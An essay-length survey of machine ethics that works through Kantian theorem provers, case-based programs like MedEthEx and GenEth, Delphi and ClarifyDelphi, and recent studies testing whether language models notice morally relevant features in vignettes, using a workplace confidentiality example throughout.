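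Kant's test attracted some researchers because it looks like something a computer could run. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, considered a machine that sorts acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking each maxim for consistency. He warned that such a test may be "vacuous", because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

Suppose the machine receives Daniel's plain maxim of making something up when his manager asks about a colleague. Even if everybody did this, it would be logically possible for every manager to believe every word. The contradiction appears only when someone adds that managers stop believing people who always make things up. Powers suggested giving the machine subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules, which would have to supply facts like this one.

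*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) compares three views of how the categorical imperative works. On the first, a machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. The second adds commonsense reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, we assume that Tweety the bird can fly until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. On the third, moral deliberation resembles revising a set of beliefs to make room for a new one. The second and third views are closer to how people think, but they require someone to supply more material, such as default assumptions or a set of commitments to revise.

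### Putting Daniel's lie through a theorem prover

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a working version of the test in Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks them. Singh's version takes each maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal. A person wills the maxim if she does the act whenever the circumstance holds, and the maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when she wills it. The test prohibits a maxim that would stop being effective once everyone willed it.

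One of Singh's examples is lying, and the same proof applies to Daniel's plumber story. The circumstance is that his manager asks why Ruth left early, the act is saying that she had to let a plumber in, and the goal is for his manager to believe it.

1. Suppose everyone wills this maxim. Then everyone in this circumstance tells the plumber story.
2. If everyone utters the same false statement, nobody believes it.
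3. So the manager does not believe Daniel, and his goal fails.
4. Daniel wills the maxim but does not get what he wanted, so the maxim is not effective.
5. The program therefore prohibits it.

Before the program could prove any of this, a person had to divide the situation into circumstance, act and goal. She also had to state that the plumber story is false, that Daniel knows this, and that his goal depends on someone believing it. Step 2 is a further assumption, which Singh calls the convention of trust. These inputs are reasonable, but anyone who chooses them has already decided to treat the act as a lie. If she instead enters the maxim about protecting a friend's privacy, the program has no information that anyone is saying anything false, so step 2 has nothing to apply to and the proof can't start.

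The program rejects maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as eating breakfast when I eat breakfast, because Singh found that accepting them made the logic inconsistent. It has no similar check for a maxim that leaves something out.

Singh also applies the program to a lie told to the murderer at the door, following Korsgaard, who argues that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. The program classifies the lie as permissible, which may well be right. But according to a comment in the code, the commonsense assumptions taken from Korsgaard's argument are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof does not use them.

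Singh acknowledges that choosing circumstances is difficult. Like Ignatz MacGillycuddy, a liar called John Doe could put his name into his maxim to pass the test, and the program cannot detect that the name is irrelevant. The program also cannot turn a real situation into a maxim. Singh leaves that to a future "input parser" and gives the example of a drone that might bomb a weapons factory, where shrapnel is likely to hurt civilians in the hospital next door. The suggested maxim is to bomb a factory next to a hospital, when at war, in order to end the war soon. This maxim mentions the hospital but omits the likely injuries to the civilians inside it.

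Another example shows how people usually settle on a maxim. Critics say that a man who marries a man fails Kant's test, because if all men did so, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often reply that his circumstance is "when I love a man" rather than "when I am a man", and this version passes. It better describes why people marry, but many who prefer it were already sure that the marriage was fine. A program that needs the test to find out whether the marriage is fine can't choose its maxim in the same way.

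Singh argues that Kantian ethics is easier to automate than consequentialism because testing a maxim takes much less information than working out everything an act will cause. The test does need less information, but that is because somebody has already left most details of the situation out of the maxim.

### A logic without circumstances

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a newer logic in which a maxim contains only an act and a purpose. It leaves out circumstances so that nobody can tailor a maxim to get a convenient verdict. In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. The logic replaces the names with variables, so the universal law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Martin Hale's name would drop out of Daniel's loaded maxim in the same way.

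However, Ruth's request is also a circumstance. A programmer could restore it by calling the act "passing on a confidence", but then she has picked out the relevant feature herself. Olson's surgeon raises the same problem. Under the logic, Karli would be wrong to murder Jan with a knife to get a job, but a surgeon could cut into a willing patient to save her life, because that still works when every surgeon does it. Olson includes the patient's willingness in the description of the act. If whoever writes the maxim forgets to mention it, cutting into patients will still save lives, and the surgeon will presumably pass whether or not the patient agreed.

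Olson says the logic needs no built-in moral intuition if it has enough non-moral background knowledge. This seems too strong, and Olson partly takes it back by acknowledging a "sincere limitation", the assumption that someone has already formulated the maxim. For example, Karli's murder of Jan is also the destruction of a collection of cells, and the logic might permit it under that description. Olson cites Herman and O'Neill for the view that finding the right description probably takes moral judgement, and plans to explore their solutions.

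### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started from consequences and duties instead of universal laws. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early program called Jeremy, which does the moral arithmetic Bentham recommended. The user names each person an act affects and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect will be and how likely it is. The program converts the first estimate to a number from 2 to −2 and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results.

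Suppose Daniel enters only his manager. Telling him about the clinic is very likely to please him somewhat, which scores 0.8. Refusing is somewhat likely to annoy him a little, which scores −0.5, so the program recommends telling. If Daniel also enters Ruth, who is very likely to be very unhappy if he tells, telling scores 0.8 − 1.6, or −0.8. Assuming a refusal doesn't change Ruth's feelings, the program now recommends refusing, though its arithmetic is correct in both cases.

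Anderson and colleagues thought this kind of utilitarianism too willing to sacrifice individuals, so they built a program called MedEthEx around several duties. It advises on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program compares the two options by scoring each on three duties from a well-known theory of medical ethics, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

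In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The team's ethicist, drawing on published work in medical ethics, judged that the health worker should accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own. The program received four of the eighteen possible cases of this kind, with the right answer to each. It then looked for general conditions that fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. One condition it found is that an option is better if it scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy, whatever the other scores. Another is that an option is better if it scores at least 1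 point higher on avoiding harm and no more than 2 points lower on autonomy. Together, the conditions amount to the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some preventable harm or the loss of a large benefit.

The program learned a plausible principle from four cases, which is impressive. It learned how the duties weigh against each other, in the form of thresholds, but people gave it the duties, the scale, the correct answers and every score.

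A one-point difference in the scores a health worker enters can change the program's advice. Accepting a refusal scores +2 on autonomy if she believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if she does not. Suppose a patient's refusal will probably kill him, and his brother has been pressing him to refuse, but the nurse hasn't noticed. She enters +2, and the program advises her to accept. If she had noticed, she would have entered +1. Accepting would then lead by only 2 on autonomy, so the first condition would no longer hold. Trying again would lead by 4 on avoiding harm and trail by 2 on autonomy, which meets the second condition, so the program would advise her to try again.

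Anderson and colleagues' design includes an interface for users who need help with scoring. It presents questions about each duty, based on knowledge from ethicists. A question about pressure from relatives might well lead the user to consider the brother, but only because an ethicist had already thought of relatives.

### Adding features as cases come in

Anderson and Anderson (2014) built GenEth, a program that starts with no list of features. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, names the features that matter in each, scores them and says which action is better. The program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature and revises its principle to fit the cases.

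The example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist names preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy as the relevant features. In the third case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist adds keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Leaving the driver in control scores 2 higher than taking over on both autonomy and preventing harm, but 2 lower on the speed limit. The ethicist judges that the car should not take over.

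GenEth can also detect that its list of features is too short. Suppose the list contained only autonomy and speed, and someone entered two drivers with identical scores, one racing to hospital and the other showing off. The ethicist would let the first drive on and stop the second. The program can't fit both answers to the same scores, so the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. This is a good response to the worry that nobody can list the relevant features in advance, because the ethicist can add them as new cases reveal them.

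But the program detects only that a feature is missing, and only when two answers conflict. The ethicist has to see that the missing feature is the hospital. If Anton and his neighbours entered every case from their street, they would agree that each lower-caste person should take off her shoes, and the program would learn their rule without prompting them for another feature. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That precaution is sensible, but it would not help in Anton's town, where everyone whose opinion counts agrees.

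Dancy would object that GenEth treats more of any given feature as always better or always worse. If holists like him are right, the same feature can count for an action in one case and against an action in another, and the ethicist will have to add another feature whenever that happens.

### Writing the salience rules by hand

Singh suggests that future work could use "moral closeness" heuristics to decide which circumstances belong in a maxim. A programmer could write these much as Herman writes her rules of moral salience. An office assistant's program might have one rule that if a reply is false, the maxim must include that fact, and another that if a reply repeats something a person asked to keep private, the maxim must include the request.

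Such rules would put the falsehood into the kind maxim and keep John Doe's name out of his. But some other part of the program has to recognise the cases the rules cover, so the regress returns. Herman can answer that upbringing has already shaped what Daniel hears, but a programmer can't say that about a sentence stored in a file. The frame problem also returns, because the program must decide which facts to compare with which rules. And a programmer who grew up on Anton's street may leave humiliation out of her file.

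### Letting a trained model write the maxim

A program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state what humiliations or confidences have in common, so shapelessness is less of an obstacle. Delphi, a model from the early 2020s, learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. A user typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi classed it as bad, ok or good. Singh reports that an early version output the answer that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy, and complains that nobody can determine why, because Delphi has no explicit ethical theory.

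A hybrid system would use a trained model to pick out the relevant features and a rule to judge them. Sanwoolu (2025) argues that Kantian ethics could guide AI in this way. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense and lack practical judgement, but considers a mechanism in transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, functionally equivalent to it. This mechanism would let them form maxims that take account of morally salient facts. The universal law test would then apply to those maxims.

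This is an argument that such a system is possible, without a built example. If the argument is right, the network could serve as Singh's missing input parser. It would also help with the regress, since a trained network can respond to a lowered voice without consulting a sentence about lowered voices. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably language models detect such things.

The circle that troubled Herman would remain. The network's training would replace an upbringing, and the theorem prover could only check that a verdict follows from the maxim it receives. If the network left humiliation out of Anton's maxim, the machine would permit his action and give a valid proof, which might make him more confident than his neighbours' approval did.

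O'Neill requires people to test the maxim they are really acting on, but a model that both chose an act and wrote the maxim for it could produce a kind maxim for a lie, just as Martin, in the version where he dislikes Ruth, tells himself that he is teaching the team. A second model could write the maxim instead, from Daniel's position across the table. That would guard against convenient wording, but not against anything both models had learned to overlook.

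### Asking for what is missing

A program could also ask the user for more information before giving a verdict. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to do this. In their example, offering someone a cup of coffee is usually nice but is irresponsible if the person is a toddler.

1. The model proposes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. A second model imagines two answers, one that supports the usual judgement (a colleague) and one that weakens it (a toddler).
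3. Delphi judges the situation twice, once with each answer added.
4. The further apart Delphi's two judgements are, the larger the reward the model gets for its question.

Delphi judges a situation by assigning probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good". Pyatkin and colleagues measured the distance between two judgements with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are the same. Asking when someone offered the coffee earns little reward, because the time rarely changes Delphi's judgement.

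Pyatkin and colleagues tested ClarifyDelphi's questions by asking crowdworkers whether they could think of one answer that would support their own judgement of a situation and another that would reverse it. The questions scored 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.37 for questions that simply asked why. The gain is modest, and a "why" question takes very little effort to produce. People did not agree on what to ask. When five workers each wrote a question about the same situation, at least two wrote exactly the same one only about 10 per cent of the time.

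Asking questions has advantages over using a list. The program only has to find a question whose answer might change the verdict, rather than check every feature that could matter, so the frame problem is less severe. Questions could also help someone who has forgotten a relevant fact. If Daniel asked whether he may tell his manager why a colleague left early, the question "How do you know why she left?" might remind him of what Ruth said.

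But the reward depends on Delphi. If Delphi gives much the same verdict whether or not an act humiliates someone, the model gets no reward for questions about humiliation and will learn not to generate them. Its questions will therefore leave out features that Delphi's verdicts don't reflect. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and that most of the crowdworkers behind the data were in the United States.

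ClarifyDelphi also puts its questions to the person who wants advice, whereas Herman's considerate dentist asks the patient whether it hurts. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the model's "why" questions were mostly about the advice-seeker's motives, and that it seldom asked how things looked to the other people involved. If Martin described his Monday meeting, it would probably ask why he was showing the team Ruth's mistakes, and he would say he wanted everyone to learn from them. Even if it asked how Ruth felt, he would say she was concentrating.

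## Do language models notice the morally relevant features of a situation?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give sensible answers to many moral questions. It is harder to tell whether they can find the morally relevant features for themselves, because whoever wrote the question has usually picked them out already. A researcher might use the clinic case to test this.

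> Ruth told Daniel in confidence that she was going to a clinic. Their manager asks Daniel why she left early. Should Daniel lie to protect her privacy, or betray her trust?

A model has to notice very little to answer this well, because the photocopier and the missing goodbye are no longer mentioned, and the words "in confidence", "lie" and "betray" identify what matters.

A *pre-highlighted vignette* is a test story written with its morally relevant features already marked for the reader. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways vignette writers mark these features.

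1. They keep only the details that obviously matter morally. Ruth's request stays in the story, but the fact that she had finished her work does not.
2. They use words that already carry a judgement, such as "steal", "lie" or "save".
3. They present an explicit dilemma, usually ending with a choice between two options, so the reader knows that a moral decision is due.
4. They leave out things that might catch the reader's eye without mattering, such as the weather, the furniture or a brand name.
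5. They benefit from the ordinary expectation that people mention only what is relevant. A reader who saw no significance in the clinic would still assume it mattered, because the author mentioned it.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models. Almost all of them used stories of this kind, and only one made models pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. Three quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. A high score on such a test shows that a model can judge a case after a person has picked out the features that matter. That ability would not help Martin, who would ask a chatbot how to teach a team from its mistakes without mentioning Ruth.

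### Twelve published stories and twelve new ones

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how models do when the morally relevant features are highlighted less. In both, models and people read short stories, listed the features the main character should consider, weighted them, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and said what further information might help. Raters then compared two sets of answers at a time and chose the better set on each task.

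The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections. In one, a man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife. Six models and 22 members of the public answered, and 590 raters compared their answers.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took stories from an unpublished collection, so the stories could not have been in the models' training data. They had GPT-4o, one of the six models, edit 30 stories to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant features with irrelevant detail. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. This time, professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 raters evaluated the answers.

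In one of the new stories, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a cat. It is a warm day after rain. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The three young children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. A train goes past and dogs bark. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable, and his boss instructs him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never uses the word "neglect", so the reader has to notice that the children may be neglected.

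Kilov and colleagues analysed the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score, β. They set the score for lay people at 0. The probability that a rater prefers a system's answer to the lay answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

A score of 0 means raters are equally likely to prefer either answer. GPT-4o's score of 0.33 in the first experiment corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of −0.35 in the second to about 41 per cent. The table gives the scores for identifying morally salient features, with win rates in brackets. "No clear difference" means the system did not differ significantly from lay people.

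| System | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Philosophers | Did not take part | No clear difference |

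Four models beat lay people on the published stories. On the new stories, no model beat them and three did worse. The differences are moderate, since even the lowest win rate in the table was two in five.

The models had trouble mostly with finding and weighting features. On the new stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than lay people at weighting, but no system differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than lay people at suggesting what else it would help to know. This skill is useful for a system that may have missed something, and ClarifyDelphi is based on the same idea.

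### What could explain the reversal?

Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because those tests remove the task of working out what is relevant. Their results fit this conclusion, but the second set of stories was new and also had more irrelevant detail. The models may have seen the published stories, or discussions of them, during training, particularly Heinz's dilemma, which is famous. Some of the models' lead in the first experiment could therefore come from memory, and that part would have disappeared on new stories even without irrelevant detail.

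The human answers were also better than typical ones. Kilov and colleagues picked the best of four to six lay answers to each published story, but used the first answer each model gave. This difference makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less worrying. It does not explain why the results reversed, because they chose the human answers in much the same way both times.

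The raters are a more serious difficulty. They were also lay people, and a rater who overlooks the children in Ethan's story may not give an answer credit for mentioning them. On average, about 73 per cent of raters agreed with the majority about which answer was better. This is only modestly above chance, since a little over 60 per cent would have been in the majority if groups of this size had chosen by tossing coins.

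This also makes the philosophers' result hard to interpret. Perhaps years of studying ethics don't make people better at noticing what matters, which would fit Herman's and McDowell's emphasis on upbringing. Or the philosophers may have noticed things that lay raters did not value. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the style of the answers may also have influenced raters. Most raters in the first experiment lived in North America and most in the second in Britain, so the two groups may have differed in how much they liked a chatbot's style.

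GPT-4o had edited the new stories, which may have given it an advantage on them, and it was not among the models that did worse. Twelve stories, mostly about personal dilemmas, are also a small sample of the moral situations people face.

Finally, the new stories removed only some of the highlighting. Most still end by asking what the character should do, and several offer two options. The instructions also told the models to expect questions about moral aspects of a story, whereas John had no such warning about the woman with the shopping bags on the subway. Even a perfect score on these stories would not show that a model would notice a moral problem while doing another task, such as laying out Martin's slides.

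### A thousand stories for newer models

Newer versions have replaced all six models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and reached a more optimistic conclusion.

The researchers used a different method, without human answers or raters. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of short moral stories and selected 1,000 of them. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a story, then listed them again after the researchers had added an unrelated anecdote, some irrelevant details or a chat history about something else. A model that can identify the morally relevant features should list much the same ones both times.

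To compare the two lists, the researchers used a separate program to turn each feature into a string of numbers representing its meaning. They matched each feature on one list with the closest feature on the other, then averaged the similarity scores. A score of 1 would mean that the program treated the matched features as having the same meaning. Lists for unrelated stories averaged about 0.61, which served as the baseline.

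The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, well above the floor in every condition. The noise often changed how many features they listed, but the researchers think this is mostly because the models split the same content into more or fewer items. A much smaller model, added to check the measure, sometimes scored near or below the floor, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

But it could easily miss the kind of failure that matters in the clinic case. Suppose a model names five features of Daniel's situation, and each would normally have a match that scores 0.86. The noise then makes the model drop Ruth's request, and the closest remaining feature scores only 0.61. The average falls to (4 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 5, or 0.81. That is still within the reported range, although the model has dropped the feature that should decide what Daniel says.

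A model could also get a perfect score for consistency while missing the same morally relevant feature every time. For example, it could fail to mention Ruth's humiliation both when it read about Martin's meeting and when the story also included the weather. Kilov and colleagues accept that stable answers are necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the stories without noise, but those comparisons used other models and other stories.

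The stories' wording also made the moral features obvious before any irrelevant details were added. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 for "a clear moral tension" and preferred stories with strongly moral vocabulary. They then told the model to add irrelevant details without changing the existing wording. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o had removed the morally loaded words. The newer models therefore had to find features in a longer text, but the wording still pointed to them, which made the task easier than finding features described in neutral terms. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies, though the newer models may well be better too.

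### A bad smell before a hit-and-run

A model can name the right features and still let the wrong ones affect its decision. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, drawing on experiments suggesting that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

The researchers collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short narratives and half images. The narratives described pleasant things such as a picnic, neutral ones such as getting ready for work, or unpleasant ones such as a foul smell. The researchers excluded extreme events such as a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from a duty. They placed the distractors before moral questions from three existing collections and tested four models, three of them small.

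Some of the questions were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, reading an unpleasant narrative first lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the action that followed the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Most of the fall came from adding any narrative at all, since the largest gap between unpleasant and neutral narratives was a little over 10 points.

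Unpleasant narratives also made some models judge other people more harshly. Qwen3-4B became over 20 points more likely to call an everyday act wrong. GPT-4.1, the only larger model, changed much less. The narratives made it less likely to follow the rule in the clear cases, but had no statistically significant effect on its judgements of everyday acts or of disputes posted on Reddit.

Kilov and colleagues (2026) used the same narratives and found that the features models listed changed little. The two results would be compatible even if the studies had tested the same models, because someone in a foul mood may see that a stranger is hurt and still be less inclined to stop.

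### When should the answer change?

A model could pass every test with distractors by ignoring almost everything. To show that it responds to the right things, researchers also have to change something that matters. In the clinic case, they might move the manager's question from the photocopier to the coffee machine, which should not change the advice to Daniel. They might also have Ruth ask Daniel to explain her absence to anyone who wonders, which should change it. A model that always recommends discretion passes the first test but fails the second. The first test is still needed, because a model that reacts to every new detail may pass only the second.

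Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on changes of the second kind, or at least on changes known to affect people's judgements. They began with 302 dilemmas in which someone must either follow a moral rule or break it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways:

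- by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do or the harm it would prevent
- by describing the victims' suffering vividly, with phrases such as "terrified screams"
- by turning strangers into people close to the character, such as family.

Each model answered every version 60 times, with the wording of the question and the order of the options varied. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all of them were more willing to break it in the rewritten versions, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that had followed the rule most strictly shifted about as much as the others.

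Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgments shifted most when the victims were close to the character (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the consequences (8.3 points). On average, the models shifted most when the consequences were spelled out and least when the victims were close. Some models agreed fairly well with people about the original dilemmas but responded differently from them to the changes. With only 20 dilemmas, the comparison is rough.

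The three changes differ in how well they test whether a model responds to what matters. Making the hostages family changes a fact about the case. The other two changes mostly make existing facts more salient, since the hostages were already in danger and presumably frightened. If a model had weighed their danger properly the first time, spelling it out should have made little difference. Highlighting affects people's verdicts, and the shift suggests that it affects models' verdicts too, as well as the features they list.

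Even when the change is to family members, people disagree about whether the verdict should change. Many think a parent may break the law to get medicine for her own child even if she wouldn't do so for a stranger, while others call that favouritism. Anton would have expected the verdict to change if the hostages belonged to the lower caste. Researchers can measure how much a model's verdict changes, but they need a view about which features are relevant to say whether it should have changed.

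### Good answers and the reasons behind them

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly for testing what models respond to. It distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that recommends keeping every secret performs well in the clinic case, but its answer doesn't depend on Ruth's request.

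Anyone who wants to test a model's moral competence faces three difficulties. The first is the *facsimile problem*, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the possibility that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Asking a model for its reasons doesn't remove this possibility, because it can imitate reasons too. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, including non-moral ones, and a test has to separate these from details that should make no difference. The third is pluralism. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the concern is that a model may answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

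Haas and colleagues recommend both confirmatory tests and adversarial ones, which try to make a model fail. Changing Ruth's request would be a simple adversarial test, since a model that had merely learned to praise discretion would give the wrong advice. Their reason for wanting such tests is practical: competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", they write in a passage quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. A model that gets a familiar case right for the wrong reason may go wrong when the case changes.

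*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models as they processed stories about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and found a pattern for each concern. The researchers then gave the models ordinary Reddit posts that people had labelled, without showing them the labels. The models' activity distinguished the posts much as the human labels did. Artificially strengthening a pattern shifted the models' moral responses in the direction the researchers expected.

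This is evidence against the idea that models only copy moral phrases. It is also closer to unprompted noticing than a vignette is, because nobody wrote the posts as a test. But the five concerns are much broader than what Daniel has to notice. A model might detect that a conversation involves loyalty without connecting the manager's question to what Ruth said the day before. It could also make that connection and not use it in its answer.

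### Rules and discretion in a developer's guidance

Developers also try to influence what their models treat as important. Anthropic has published texts about the character and behaviour it wants its model, Claude, to have. *Governing AI through character*, a critique of these texts, finds that they leave Claude some discretion, for instance to disagree openly or to refuse a harmful request, but treat certain other kinds of disagreement as misalignment. Anthropic exercises much of the judgement itself beforehand, when it chooses the principles, the labels for training examples and the thresholds.

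The critique calls part of this process *moral compression*, turning varied moral views and disagreements into a portable principle, label, score or list. Compression makes training possible because people can then rank examples and count behaviours. But general terms such as "helpful", "honest", "harmless" and "respectful" can conflict in a particular case, and groups understand them differently.

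Like Herman's rules of moral salience, terms such as "helpful" and "respectful" help only a model that can recognise the cases they cover. Suppose Martin asks Claude to make a slide for Monday's meeting listing the mistakes in Ruth's report. Being helpful means making a clear slide, and being respectful might mean first asking whether Ruth knows about it. But Claude has a reason to ask only if it notices that the slide could humiliate her.
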